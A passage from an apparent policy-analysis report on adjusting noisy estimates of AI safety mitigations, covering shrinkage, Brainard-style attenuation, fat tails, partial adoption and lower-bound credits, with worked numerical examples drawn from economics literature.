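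The best-known version is the James-Stein estimator. With K mitigations, each estimated with the same standard error σ, it is

credit for mitigation k = x̄ + (1 − c)(xₖ − x̄), where c = min[(K − 3)σ²/S², 1].

Here x̄ is the average of the K estimates and S² is the sum of their squared distances from it. The estimates vary both because the true effects differ and because of noise, so their variance is about τ² + σ². The quantity (K − 3)/S² estimates 1/(τ² + σ²), so c estimates σ²/(τ² + σ²), the weight on the prior. Capping c at 1 keeps an estimate from moving past the average.

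The method needs at least four mitigations, because with three, K − 3 is zero and the estimates don't move. If the developer took the mean from elsewhere, the factor would be K − 2 and three would be enough. A spread estimated from so few results is very rough.

Suppose she has tested eight filters and measured reductions of 12, 7, 5, 3, 0, −2, −4 and −5 points, each with a standard error of 6 points. Their average is 2 and S² is 240, so c = 5 × 36/240 = 0.75. Each estimate therefore moves three quarters of the way to the average. The best filter is credited with 4.5 points, barely enough to justify using it, and the worst with 0.25.

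In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, for a large enough set of effects, raw estimates are never the most accurate choice as measured by total squared error. Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, tested how much shrinkage helps in practice. They took 17 Facebook experiments with between 3 and 72 versions of a message, treated the measured results as the truth, and simulated new data with a fifth of the sample. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by about 15 percent on average and by about half in two experiments, and increased it in none. About ten versions were enough to get most of the benefit.

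The real gain was probably larger, because measured results are more spread out than true effects, which makes shrinkage look less useful than it is. But the Facebook messages differed only in things like wording and images. A filter, a monitor and a change in training have much less in common, so there is less reason to expect their effects to cluster around one average.

Stein's result also concerns the whole set, but a developer mostly cares about the winner. In Bakshy and Sekhon's simulations, shrinkage made the estimates more accurate for most versions but less accurate for some extreme ones, whose 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time. They mention a variant that shrinks outlying results less, but they kept the ordinary method because they were more worried about excessive optimism.

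Someone who distrusts priors may prefer to judge shrinkage by its worst-case regret. Ishihara and Kurisu compared deciding which groups to treat by each group's own estimate, by the average over all groups, or by a mixture of the two. Their mixture depends on κ, the maximum distance between any group's true effect and the average effect. If all K groups' estimates have the same standard error σ, the mixture has lower worst-case regret than the unshrunk estimates when κ is below 0.75(1 − 1/K)σ. Above that level, the mixture becomes the unshrunk rule. It has lower worst-case regret than the overall average when κ exceeds 0.68σ.

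For a developer with a standard error of 6 points in each of a dozen categories of harmful request, both conditions hold only in a narrow range just above 4 points. With very many categories, the range widens to between 2 and 4.5 points. The proofs cover only these ranges, though the mixture may also do well outside them. But in some of Ishihara and Kurisu's two-group calculations, deciding by the overall average had a lower worst-case regret than the mixture.

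Their planner doesn't need a prior, but she does need a value for κ. If she sets it too high, she is still guaranteed to do no worse than with the unshrunk rule. If she sets it too low, her worst regret can rise, by up to 50 percent if she assumes 80 percent of the true value, although no such increase appeared in the two-group calculations. Ishihara and Kurisu also applied the method to a job-training program with 24 groups of participants, where the benefit was not statistically significant for any group. Shrinkage extended the training to some groups that their own estimates would have excluded when κ was $500 of earnings, but it changed no decisions when κ was $1,000. The planner therefore has to know something about how similar the groups are, which is close to the information a prior would contain.

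### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky's 2011 essay extended the argument for shrinkage beyond statistics. He objected to donors who multiplied rough guesses together and gave to the charity with the highest result. These donors reasoned that their guesses were as likely to be too low as too high. He pointed out that, by this reasoning, a person should let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if she guesses wildly that the money could save two lives through medical research. He also worried that if donors ignore how well founded an estimate is, charities gain by announcing high figures and withholding anything that might lower them. The same worry applies to developers who publish reductions in harm without a margin of error.

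Karnofsky's most striking result concerns extravagant claims. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X that is so rough that its standard error is also X. The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + X²), so the posterior mean is

X/(X² + 1).

A claim of 1 gets a credit of 0.5, and a claim of 10 gets only 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim gets less credit because the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the standard error stays at 6 points whatever the result, as in the running example, a higher estimate always gets more credit.

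Karnofsky thought donors could rarely apply the formula well. In his view, intuition draws on far more experience than anyone can write down as a prior, so a formal adjustment may be less accurate than an intuitive one. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay and later co-founded Anthropic, agreed in the comments. He wrote that maximizing expected value was fine as a goal, but that people who calculate it explicitly are tempted to forget everything they left out.

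Karnofsky conceded that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. That risk is greater for a developer assessing her own product than for a charity evaluator with nothing to sell. The formula gives a regulator a number she can dispute, such as a prior mean of 2 points, instead of an intuition she can't check. It is therefore worth using here even if its inputs are crude, provided that the developer states them before she sees the results.

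### Which past mitigations count as similar

Setting a prior requires a reference class, the group of past cases that the new case belongs to, and Karnofsky saw no obvious way to pick one. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. Likewise, a new filter against requests for help with weapons could be compared with earlier weapons filters, with all filters or with every mitigation the company has tried. The choice matters, as these invented classes show.

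| Reference class | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Weight on the estimate | Credit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past mitigations | 2 points | 4 points | 0.31 | 5.1 points | Adopt |
| A less successful group | 0 points | 4 points | 0.31 | 3.7 points | Reject |
| A more uniform group | 2 points | 2 points | 0.10 | 3.0 points | Reject |
| A more varied group | 2 points | 8 points | 0.64 | 8.4 points | Adopt |

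The developer can at least find out where her decision changes. With the standard deviation at 4 points, she should adopt if the prior mean is above about 0.4. With the mean at 2 points, she should adopt if the standard deviation is above 3. If every class that a reasonable critic might propose leads to the same adoption decision, the choice of class doesn't affect adoption. It would still affect exposure, since the two classes that favour adoption give credits of 5.1 and 8.4 points. If the classes lead to different adoption decisions, her four evaluations can't settle the matter, and it may be worth running more.

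The record of past results usually consists of estimates, which vary more than the true effects because each contains its own error. If past mitigations had a true standard deviation of 4 points and evaluators measured each with a standard error of 6, the published figures would have a standard deviation of 7.2. A developer who used 7.2 as the spread of her prior would credit the new mitigation with 7.9 points instead of 5.1. She has to subtract the error variance first, as the James-Stein formula does automatically. Selective publication would also make the record too favourable, by raising its mean. If the evaluators had already adjusted their estimate toward past results, adjusting it again would count the prior twice and shrink the estimate too far.

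An estimate still needs shrinking when the mitigation is unlike anything before it, although the prior is harder to choose. Suppose a company builds its first monitor that reads a model's internal computations instead of its answers. Even if the company considers the record of filters and safety training irrelevant, taking the 12-point estimate at face value is equivalent to using a prior with an unlimited spread, under which an effect of 20 points was as likely beforehand as one of 2. Few people would believe that, even of a new technique. Karnofsky made the same objection to donors who said they could trust rough estimates because they had only a weak prior.

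For a new technique, it is better to use a broader class, such as other techniques when they were new, and accept a wider spread. In the table above, doubling the standard deviation from 4 to 8 points raises the credit to 8.4, which gives a promising new technique much of the benefit of the doubt. Whether the prior mean for new techniques should also be as high as 2 points is an empirical question, and the company that invented the monitor is poorly placed to answer it.

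### Very large effects

The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky in the comments on the essay, agreed that one should adjust estimates toward a prior, but argued that the correct prior is often not a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. Under a bell curve, an effect ten standard deviations above the mean is so improbable that hardly any evidence could establish it. In many fields a few interventions work far better than the rest, and a developer who assumed a bell curve would dismiss them as flukes.

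A distribution is fat-tailed if extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found extremely fat tails in the effects of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. It concluded that a company in this situation should test many ideas, possibly with a small sample for each, because a rare large success will show up even in a small sample. If the tails are thinner, a few large experiments are better.

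Fat tails in the prior change how much to shrink the estimate. Suppose 19 mitigations in 20 come from the prior of the running example, and the twentieth comes from a much wider bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is still 6.

| Measured reduction | Credit with the original prior | Credit with the fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 5.1 points | 5.3 points |
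| 22 points | 8.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 27 points | 9.7 points | 17.9 points |

The tails make almost no difference to a 12-point result, because an ordinary mitigation with a lucky result is still the more likely explanation. At 27 points, that much luck would be rarer than a breakthrough, so the developer should keep most of the estimate. The objection therefore doesn't justify using the raw 12 points in the running example, but it would be a reason not to apply the same 0.31 weight to every result.

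Nobody knows how fat the tails are for safety mitigations, and changes to a search engine are weak evidence about it. A reduction in the harmful-answer rate can't exceed the rate itself, which limits how extreme an effect can be. Errors can also have fat tails. For example, if a judge model fails to recognise a new style of harmful answer, a mitigation that does nothing could appear to reduce the rate by 27 points. If such failures are about as common as breakthroughs, a very large estimate deserves much less credit than the right-hand column suggests, and the developer should read a sample of the answers before she relies on it.

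## Responding less when the effect is uncertain

The raw estimate of 12 points led the developer to a strength of 0.83, and the shrunken estimate of 5.1 points to 1.97. In neither case did she allow for the chance that the effect is larger or smaller than she expects. She wants to remove 10 points, but a strength of 1.97 removes almost 16 if the true effect is 8 points and fewer than 4 if it is 2 points.

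The economist William Brainard found in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) that the best policy is significantly different when a policymaker is unsure what his own actions will do. Usually he should respond less because of this uncertainty, which is called attenuation. Central bankers took up the idea in the 1990s. A Banque de France summary of later research quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose."

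### Brainard's rule

Let h be the harm the developer wants to remove and s the strength she chooses, so that the mitigation removes sθ. Let μ be the mean of her beliefs about the effect θ, and V their variance. With the squared loss of the running example, her expected loss is

E[(h − sθ)²] = (h − sμ)² + s²V.

The first term is the square of her average miss. The second is the variance of the result, which grows with the square of the strength, because doubling the strength also doubles any error in the effect she assumed. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ(h − sμ) = sV, and so

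s = μh/(μ² + V) = (h/μ) / (1 + V/μ²).

The numerator h/μ is the strength she would choose if the effect were certain to equal its mean. The denominator is greater than 1 whenever there is any uncertainty about the effect, so she chooses a weaker response. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, explains this by an asymmetry. A strong response makes the outcome more volatile than a weak one does, and the policymaker accepts missing the target on average in return for less volatility. Uncertainty about harm from unrelated causes creates no such asymmetry, which is why it dropped out of the calculation under certainty equivalence.

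Suppose first that the developer believes the raw estimate, with a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 6. V/μ² is 36/144 = 0.25, so she divides 0.83 by 1.25 and gets a strength of 0.67. She now expects to remove 8 points instead of 10. Her expected loss is 2² + 0.67² × 36 = 20, compared with 25 at a strength of 0.83.

How much the developer should hold back depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, called the coefficient of variation. Batini, Martin and Salmon, in a 1999 article for the Bank of England, describe it as a summary of the trade-off between missing the target on average and adding uncertainty. If the ratio is 0.25, she should reduce the strength by 6 percent; if it is 0.5, by 20 percent; and if the standard deviation is as large as the mean, by half. Under this rule, she should do nothing only if the expected effect is zero.

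The economist Alan Blinder, who made the principle popular among central bankers, said it was to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". He called it extremely wise but, according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), admitted that it was not robust. Its effect may be modest even where it holds. In a study of US interest rates by Brian Sack, cited by Batini and colleagues, allowing for this kind of uncertainty made the best response to shocks only somewhat smaller.

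### Shrinking the estimate and shrinking the response

Attenuation and shrinkage are different corrections, though both make the developer more cautious. Shrinkage changes the effect she expects, and attenuation then allows for the uncertainty that remains. With a mean of 5.1 points and a variance of 11.1, Brainard's rule divides the strength of 1.97 by 1.43, which gives 1.38.

The table compares the four possible strengths. The last two columns assume that the prior and standard error behind the shrunken beliefs are both correct.

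| How she sets the strength | Strength | Reduction she should expect | Expected squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 0.83 | 4.2 points | 41 |
| Raw estimate, with attenuation | 0.67 | 3.4 points | 49 |
| Shrunken estimate | 1.97 | 10.0 points | 43 |
| Shrunken estimate, with attenuation | 1.38 | 7.0 points | 30 |

Attenuating the raw estimate gives the worst result of the four. The developer has overestimated the effect, so she is already applying too little of the mitigation, and attenuating makes her apply even less. Shrinking the estimate without attenuating is slightly worse than using the raw estimate, because she then applies the mitigation at a high strength, which multiplies the remaining uncertainty. Making both corrections, however, reduces the expected loss by about a quarter.

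Shrinkage can also lower the recommended strength. If the remaining standard deviation stays at 3.3 points while the credit falls, the recommended strength rises to a peak of 1.50 when the credit is also 3.3 points, then falls back to 0.83 when the credit is 1 point. A mitigation that weak mostly adds unpredictability, and the developer would do better to look for another one.

### When the effect depends on the size of the hazard

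So far h has been a fixed number, but the amount of harm that needs removing can change after the developer has chosen the strength. If it varies independently of the mitigation's effect, she can use its mean. If the two vary together, she can't. Let h now be the mean of the harm to be removed, and C its covariance with θ, which is positive if the mitigation tends to work better when there is more harm. The expected loss gains a term −2sC, and the best strength becomes

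s = (μh + C)/(μ² + V).

A positive covariance between the mitigation's effect and the underlying level of harm is a reason to apply the mitigation more strongly, because its effect is then largest when the developer needs it most. For example, a filter that blocks a fixed share of harmful answers lowers their rate by more percentage points when that rate is higher. If the covariance is negative, the developer has reason to apply the mitigation less strongly. A filter trained on last year's jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, works worst when attackers find a new kind of jailbreak, which is also when harm is likely to be highest.

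In the running example, suppose the harm to be removed has a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4. The best strength rises from 1.38 to 1.56 if the harm's correlation with the effect is 0.5, and falls to 1.20 if the correlation is −0.5. As Brainard recognised, a large enough covariance can cancel the attenuation. In this example, even with a perfect correlation, the standard deviation of the harm would have to exceed 6.6 points before the developer should use a strength above 1.97.

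An average reduction over all prompts contains no information about this covariance. The developer could get a rough idea of its sign by checking whether the reduction is larger or smaller on the kinds of request where the model did worst without the mitigation.

### Dividing the work between two mitigations

If the developer knew the effects exactly, one mitigation would be enough to remove the 10 points and a second would be redundant. Uncertainty gives her a reason to use both. Suppose she has a filter and a monitor, and expects each to remove 5.1 points at strength 1, with a standard deviation of 3.3. She divides a total strength s equally between them. The average reduction is the same as before, but the variance of the result is now s²V(1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in her beliefs. The best total strength is therefore

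s = μh / [μ² + V(1 + ρ)/2].

If the effects are uncorrelated, the total is 1.62, or 0.81 for each mitigation. The developer can respond more strongly because a monitor that works better than expected may offset a filter that works worse, and her expected squared miss falls from 30 to 18. If the effects are perfectly correlated, the total is 1.38, the same as with a single mitigation, and she gains nothing by splitting the work between two.

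Most real pairs probably lie in between. Two filters built on the same model may fail on the same requests. The developer's beliefs can be correlated even when the mitigations have little in common, for example if the same faulty judge graded both. With a correlation of 0.5, the total strength for two mitigations is 1.49. Adding more mitigations with the same correlation would never raise the total above 1.62.

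The calculation assumes that the two reductions can be added. If the filter and the monitor catch mostly the same harmful answers, using both removes fewer than the sum of what each removes alone, so she would first have to test them together.

### What counts as a smaller response

"Respond less" is ambiguous advice for someone managing a risk, because Brainard's rule can support two responses with opposite effects on harm. A developer might apply a filter less strongly, which leaves more harm in place, or allow a smaller increase in use in response to the filter, which reduces harm.

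Suppose, as before, that 30 percent of answers to risky requests were harmful without the mitigation, and that the developer wants total harm to stay the same as use grows. With the mitigation at strength 1, the harmful rate is 30 − θ percent. If she multiplies use by n, she wants n(30 − θ) to equal 30. With a squared loss, the formula for the best n is the same as the one for the best strength, with the remaining harmful rate, 30 − θ, in place of the effect, θ.

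| Beliefs about the effect | Growth in use if the mean were certain | Growth in use with attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate: 12 points, standard deviation 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Shrunken estimate: 5.1 points, standard deviation 3.3 | 20% | 18% |

Almost all the caution about exposure comes from shrinkage. Attenuation takes off only another 2 percentage points, because an uncertainty of 3.3 points is small compared with a remaining harmful rate of about 25 percent. For strength, the uncertainty was compared with an effect of only 5.1 points, so attenuation mattered more. A regulator worried about over-expansion should therefore spend more time on the credit than on the allowance for remaining uncertainty.

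The rule moves the response toward the setting whose consequences the decision-maker knows best. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) explains that for central banks this is the normal interest rate. For a new filter it is a strength of zero, since a filter that is switched off has no effect. But a developer who has run a filter at full strength for a year knows the results of that setting best. If she is considering loosening it but is unsure how that would affect harm, by the same argument she should loosen it less than she would if she were certain.

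A developer can also take a smaller first step and reach the right strength later. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to decisions over several periods and shows that gradual adjustment is generally optimal. A developer who can change a filter's threshold every month can adjust it gradually and learn from the results as she goes.

However, learning can also favor larger steps. Suppose harm varies by about 3 points from month to month for unrelated reasons. At a strength of 1.38, we could estimate the effect from a month of live data with a standard error of 3/1.38 = 2.2 points. At 0.67, the standard error would be 4.5 points, because the effect of a weaker mitigation is harder to distinguish from the monthly variation.

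### When leaving harm is worse than removing too much

Under the squared loss, removing 2 points too many is as bad as removing 2 too few. That may be reasonable for a filter against rude language, where needless refusals matter about as much as the harm, but it is less reasonable for a filter against help with weapons. In that case, whether uncertainty still calls for a weaker response depends on how much harm the developer is trying to remove.

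The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose that a mitigation at strength s leaves a share exp(−rs) of the original harm, where r is its uncertain potency, with mean μ and variance V. Each increase in strength removes the same proportion of what is left, so harm approaches zero but never becomes negative. Strength also has a constant cost per unit. The marginal benefit of strength is the harm removed by a little more of it:

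marginal benefit = r exp(−rs).

The developer should raise the strength until the average of this quantity over her beliefs equals the cost. For a small uncertainty, the average is approximately the value at the mean plus half of V times the second derivative with respect to r:

average marginal benefit ≈ μ exp(−μs) + ½V s(μs − 2) exp(−μs).

The second term is negative when μs is below 2 and positive when it is above 2, so uncertainty is a reason to use less strength in the first case and more in the second. At μs = 2, a mitigation of average potency leaves exp(−2), or 13.5 percent, of the harm. Uncertainty therefore becomes a reason to use more strength once the developer expects to remove more than about 86 percent of the harm.

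Greater uncertainty gives much the same result. Let r be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 1. If a unit of strength costs 30 percent of the original harm, the best strength is 1.20 when r is known to be 1 and 1.06 when r is uncertain. If a unit costs only 5 percent, the best strength is 3.00 when r is known and 3.41 when it is uncertain. Uncertainty switches from lowering the best strength to raising it at a strength of 2.2, where a mitigation of average potency removes 89 percent of the harm.

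For example, at a strength of 3, a potent mitigation has already removed 99 percent of the harm, so more strength achieves little. A weak one still leaves 22 percent. Nearly all the harm the developer should expect therefore comes from the possibility that the mitigation is weak, in which case extra strength still helps.

In the running example, the developer wants to remove 10 of 30 points, or a third of the harm. That is far below the level at which attenuation reverses and uncertainty becomes a reason to apply the mitigation more strongly. A developer who wants to remove 99 percent of dangerous answers about weapons is well above that level. The exact level depends on the exponential curve. If some attacks get through at any strength, applying more of the same mitigation will eventually stop helping, and this developer will need a different one.

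Economists have also found that whether uncertainty calls for a weaker or a stronger response depends on the loss function. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, compared two models of government policy. In the model of public spending, uncertainty about the policy's effect always called for a weaker response. In the model of wage controls, the loss function also included how fairly the controls divided the burden between wages and prices. The same kind of uncertainty could then call for a weaker or a stronger response, depending on the weight given to fairness, and plausible weights could produce either result.

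### Harm that carries over

Harm left in place this month can affect next month's harm. A person who gets a dangerous answer may post the prompt that produced it, and others may copy it. If the developer doesn't know how far such prompts will spread, she has a reason to remove more harm now.

*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) found that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively to shocks, because this reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters in Söderström's model weakened the response, as in Brainard's. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), the exception for persistence goes back to a 1979 paper by Roger Craine, and several economists have since confirmed it in more complex models.

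Shupp's first model contains the same effect, and a small example with two months shows how it works. Suppose the developer knows that the mitigation removes 5 points at strength 1. There are 10 points to remove, and a strength of s costs 25s² on the scale of the squared loss. Any harm she leaves this month returns next month multiplied by some factor a, and she can't act again. Her loss is

25s² + (1 + E[a²])(10 − 5s)².

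If a is certain to be 1, the best strength is 1.33. If a has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the best strength rises to 1.50. This is because E[a²] doubles from 1 to 2, since the extra loss when harm multiplies is greater than the loss avoided when it dies out. As Shupp notes, the result depends on greater strength having a drawback. Without one, the best choice in either case would be to remove all 10 points.

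In practice the developer is likely to be uncertain about both the mitigation's effect and the spread of harm. If the effect in this example also has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the best strength falls to 1.13, below the 1.33 she would choose if she were certain about both. It would not fall below 1.33 if the spread were more dangerous or she knew the mitigation better. Uncertainty about persistence matters most for harms that can grow after the first failure, such as a jailbreak that people share, and least for isolated bad answers.

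### When other people expect the caution

In Brainard's model, the world doesn't react to the policymaker's habits. Dupraz and colleagues studied a case where it does. In their model, a central bank wants to offset a shock that pushes inflation away from its target, but is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation. If businesses know that the bank will respond only partly, they expect inflation to stay somewhat off target and set their prices accordingly, which pushes inflation further from the target. The bank responds only partly to that as well, which businesses also foresee, and so on.

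In Dupraz and colleagues' simplest model, the central bank eventually moves interest rates just as far as it would have if it ignored uncertainty, but inflation ends up further from the target. If a is the fraction of a shock that the bank chooses to offset, it leaves a share 1 − a of an unforeseen shock in place, and (1 − a)/a of a shock that businesses foresee. A bank that offsets 80 percent therefore leaves 20 percent of an unforeseen shock in place but 25 percent of a foreseen one. They call this a cautiousness bias.

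A developer faces a similar problem if attackers try harder when they expect to succeed. Using the shrunken estimate and Brainard's rule, she would aim to remove 70 percent of the 10 points of harm and leave 3. Suppose attackers add one point of harm to the original 10 for every point they expect to get through. She then has to keep raising the mitigation's strength until it reaches 1.97, the level she was trying to avoid, and 4.3 points of harm still get through. If she had committed to 1.97 at the start and attackers had believed her, she would have expected no harm to get through.

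The argument makes a strong assumption about how attackers respond. If they add only half a point for each point they expect to get through, the strength settles at 1.62, leaving 3.5 points. Many harmful answers also go to people who did not seek them, such as those in the mental-health conversations that OpenAI studied, and who are unlikely to adjust their behavior to the strength of a filter. The argument is more relevant to determined misuse, where people share information about what works.

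Dupraz and colleagues suggest that society would be better off with a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does, unless every shock comes as a surprise. A binding commitment would work better still, since the bank could then be cautious about surprises without letting expectations drift. In a version of the model in which businesses learn only gradually, the bank can hold back at first but must eventually respond in full. A developer following a similar policy would announce in advance how strongly she will respond to known kinds of misuse, and attenuate her response only to new ones. According to the Banque de France summary, the model is too stylized to estimate how much central banks lose by being cautious, and the invented figures for attackers are not an estimate either.

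Some economists plan for the worst case instead of the average and arrive at stronger responses, but Barlevy shows that worst-case planning can also lead to weaker ones.

### Adopting a mitigation for some users

Even when the choice is whether or not to adopt a mitigation, a developer could respond less by adopting it for only a fraction of users. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) shows when that would be optimal.

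Kitagawa and colleagues begin with a trial in which 100 patients do well on a new treatment and 99 do badly. Each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, while the status quo is worth zero. Under the empirical success rule, everyone would get the treatment, but if one success had been a failure, nobody would. They consider this too sensitive to chance and propose a rule that would treat 54 percent of the population in the first case and 46 percent in the second.

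Their rule follows from squaring the regret before averaging it. Let Δ be the true net benefit and d the share of people who receive the treatment. If Δ is positive, the regret is (1 − d)Δ, because a share 1 − d misses out. If Δ is negative, it is d|Δ|. Without the square, the expected regret changes at a constant rate as d increases, so the best share is always 0 or 1 unless the expected benefit is exactly zero. With the square, one large regret counts for more than two regrets of half the size, and the planner benefits from hedging. For a given set of beliefs, the best share is

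d = E[Δ² if Δ is positive, otherwise 0] / E[Δ²].

This is close to the probability that the treatment is beneficial, but it gives more weight to large effects in either direction. If the only two possibilities were a benefit and a harm of the same size, it would equal that probability.

In the running example, the shrunken estimate gives a net benefit with a mean of 1.1 points and a standard deviation of 3.3. There is a 63 percent chance that it is positive, and the best share is 74 percent. If the developer had no prior beliefs and used only the raw data, the share would be 99 percent. Kitagawa and colleagues also derive a minimax version, which keeps the largest possible average of the squared regret as small as possible. Writing t for the measured net benefit divided by its standard error, the share is

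d = exp(2.46t)/[1 + exp(2.46t)].

The measured net benefit is 8 points with a standard error of 6, so t is 1.33 and the share is 96 percent. The choice of prior again matters more than the choice of rule. The developer would withhold the mitigation from a quarter of users if she trusts the record of past mitigations, and from hardly anyone if she doesn't.

Hedging raises average regret. In one example from Kitagawa and colleagues, the true benefit is 1 and the planner sees a single measurement with a standard error of 1. Under the empirical success rule, she has a 16 percent chance of rejecting the treatment and losing the whole benefit. Under the minimax version of partial adoption, the chance of losing more than 95 percent of the benefit is 1.4 percent. But her average regret rises from 0.16 to 0.21, because she withholds the treatment from some people even when the evidence favors it.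 In the running example, adopting for 74 percent of users instead of everyone raises expected regret from 0.86 to 1.14 points.

Whether that is worth accepting depends on the reason for giving large regrets more than proportional weight. Kitagawa and colleagues justify the extra weight by pointing to planners who dislike volatile results. A developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible, net of the drawbacks, has no reason to square her regret and should adopt the mitigation for everyone. A regulator may have a reason to square hers if one large mistake would lose her the public's trust.

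How the system chooses the 74 percent also matters. If it chose at random for each request, someone who sent the same dangerous request ten times would have a 95 percent chance of reaching the unprotected version at least once. Assigning the mitigation by account would prevent this, although people could still open several accounts. For severe misuse, even a small unprotected group may attract most of the attackers, which would make the case for partial adoption much weaker.

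Partial adoption is better suited to mitigations for ordinary users, such as changes to how a model responds to someone in distress, because few people will look for the version without the mitigation. Kitagawa and colleagues justify partial adoption without assuming that the planner will learn anything from it. But a developer who chooses at random which accounts get the mitigation can also compare similar users with and without it in real use.

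## Counting only on what is nearly certain

When a developer opens a model to more people because of a new filter, overestimating the filter raises total harm, possibly for people who never agreed to the risk, while underestimating it makes some people wait longer than necessary for a useful product. Supporters of the most cautious view think overestimating is so much worse that she should count on far less than her best guess of the filter's effect.

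### The quantile rule

How much less depends on how unequal the two costs are. Let c be the credit and θ the true effect, and suppose that each point of overrating costs k times as much as a point of underrating:

loss = k(c − θ) if c is above θ, and θ − c if c is below θ.

If she raises c slightly, the loss grows at the rate k when the true effect is below c, and falls at the rate 1 when it is above. The best credit is the one at which these balance on average:

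k × P(θ < c) = 1 − P(θ < c), so P(θ < c) = 1/(1 + k).

This value of c is the 1/(1 + k) quantile of her beliefs, which means she thinks there is only a 1/(1 + k) chance that the true effect is below c. A newsagent deciding how many papers to stock faces the same problem, because an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts.

If k is 1, the developer credits the mitigation with her median estimate, which is 5.1 points in the running example. If k is 9, she uses the 10th percentile. On a bell curve this is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so she credits the mitigation with 5.1 − 1.28 × 3.3 = 0.8 points.

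The loss function suits decisions about exposure. With the 30 percent harmful rate assumed earlier, a developer who wants total harm to stay level multiplies use by n = 30/(30 − c). Total harm is then

n(30 − θ) = 30 + n(c − θ),

so each point of overrating adds about one point of harm as long as n is close to 1. With a credit of 0.8 points, she lets use grow by 3 percent instead of the 20 percent that her best guess would allow.

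k is a judgment about how bad extra harm is compared with delayed benefits, so the evaluations can't supply it. Kaur's regulator, who considers extra harm a hundred times worse, would use roughly the 1st percentile and credit the mitigation with −2.7 points. The credit is negative whenever k exceeds about 15, despite the good test result, because about three in ten mitigations in the record made matters worse and a 6 percent chance remains that this one does too. A regulator who can't accept that outcome would want use to fall slightly while the developer introduces the mitigation.

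The rule is useful when people disagree about the reference class, because its result depends less on that choice than the posterior mean does. Across the four earlier classes, the posterior mean ranges from 3.0 to 8.4 points, but the 10th percentile ranges only from −0.6 to 2.3. A more varied class gives the estimate more weight, but it also leaves more uncertainty to subtract.

It also rewards better measurement. Suppose the developer runs twelve more independent evaluations of the same quality. She can't expect them to raise her posterior mean, because if she expected that, she should have raised it already. But they will reduce the standard deviation of her beliefs from 3.3 to 2.4 points, so her credit will rise on average from 0.8 to 2.0 points. For rare harms, she may need far more tests to get a useful amount of credit.

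### Lower confidence bounds

A developer without a prior can instead subtract a margin from the raw estimate. A lower confidence bound is

x − zσ,

where x is the estimate, σ its standard error, and z depends on how often she is prepared to be wrong. For a 90 percent bound z is 1.28, which gives 12 − 1.28 × 6 = 4.3 points. For a 95 percent bound it is 1.645, which gives 2.1 points. If she repeated the evaluations many times, and the errors were independent and unbiased, a 90 percent bound would lie below the true effect nine times in ten.

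The choice of 90 or 95 percent is usually a convention. If the prior has unlimited spread, using the 95 percent bound is the same as using the quantile rule with k = 19, whether the filter is meant to stop rude jokes or instructions for a weapon. A developer who thinks one error is more or less than 19 times as bad as the other should choose another level.

The 90 percent bound of 4.3 points is also less cautious than it looks, because if the record of past mitigations is representative, there is a 41 percent chance that the true effect is below it. Bounds calculated this way are right nine times in ten across all the mitigations in the record, but they fail most often when the estimate is unusually high, because chance has inflated many of those estimates. The estimate here, 12 points, is high for this record.

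The table applies different credits to the same decision about use. The last column relies on the developer's shrunken beliefs.

| Rule for the credit | Credit | Change in use | Chance that total harm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 12.0 points | +67% | 98% |
| Posterior mean | 5.1 points | +20% | 50% |
| 90% lower bound of the raw estimate | 4.3 points | +17% | 41% |
| 95% lower bound of the raw estimate | 2.1 points | +8% | 19% |
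| 10th percentile of belief | 0.8 points | +3% | 10% |
| Posterior mean, less the raw 90% margin | −2.6 points | −8% | 1% |

The last row shows a mistake that a careful developer could easily make. She shrinks the estimate to 5.1 points because it is noisy, then subtracts 1.28 × 6 = 7.7 points for the same reason. But the shrinkage already accounts for the standard error of 6 points, and the prior has reduced the remaining uncertainty to 3.3 points. By counting the same noise twice, she acts as if overrating the mitigation were about 95 times as bad as underrating it, when she meant 9 times.

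If she reverses the order and shrinks the 4.3-point bound toward the prior mean of 2, she errs in the other direction. She gets 2.7 points, which is only the 24th percentile of her beliefs, because the shrinkage also reduces the safety margin. She avoids both mistakes by combining the prior and the data first and then taking the quantile of the result.

A regulator may still prefer the lower bound if the only available prior comes from the company seeking approval, because the company can't raise the bound by claiming that its mitigations usually work well. However, the company can raise the bound by testing many mitigations and submitting the best result, so the regulator needs to know how many it tested.

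### Planning for the worst case

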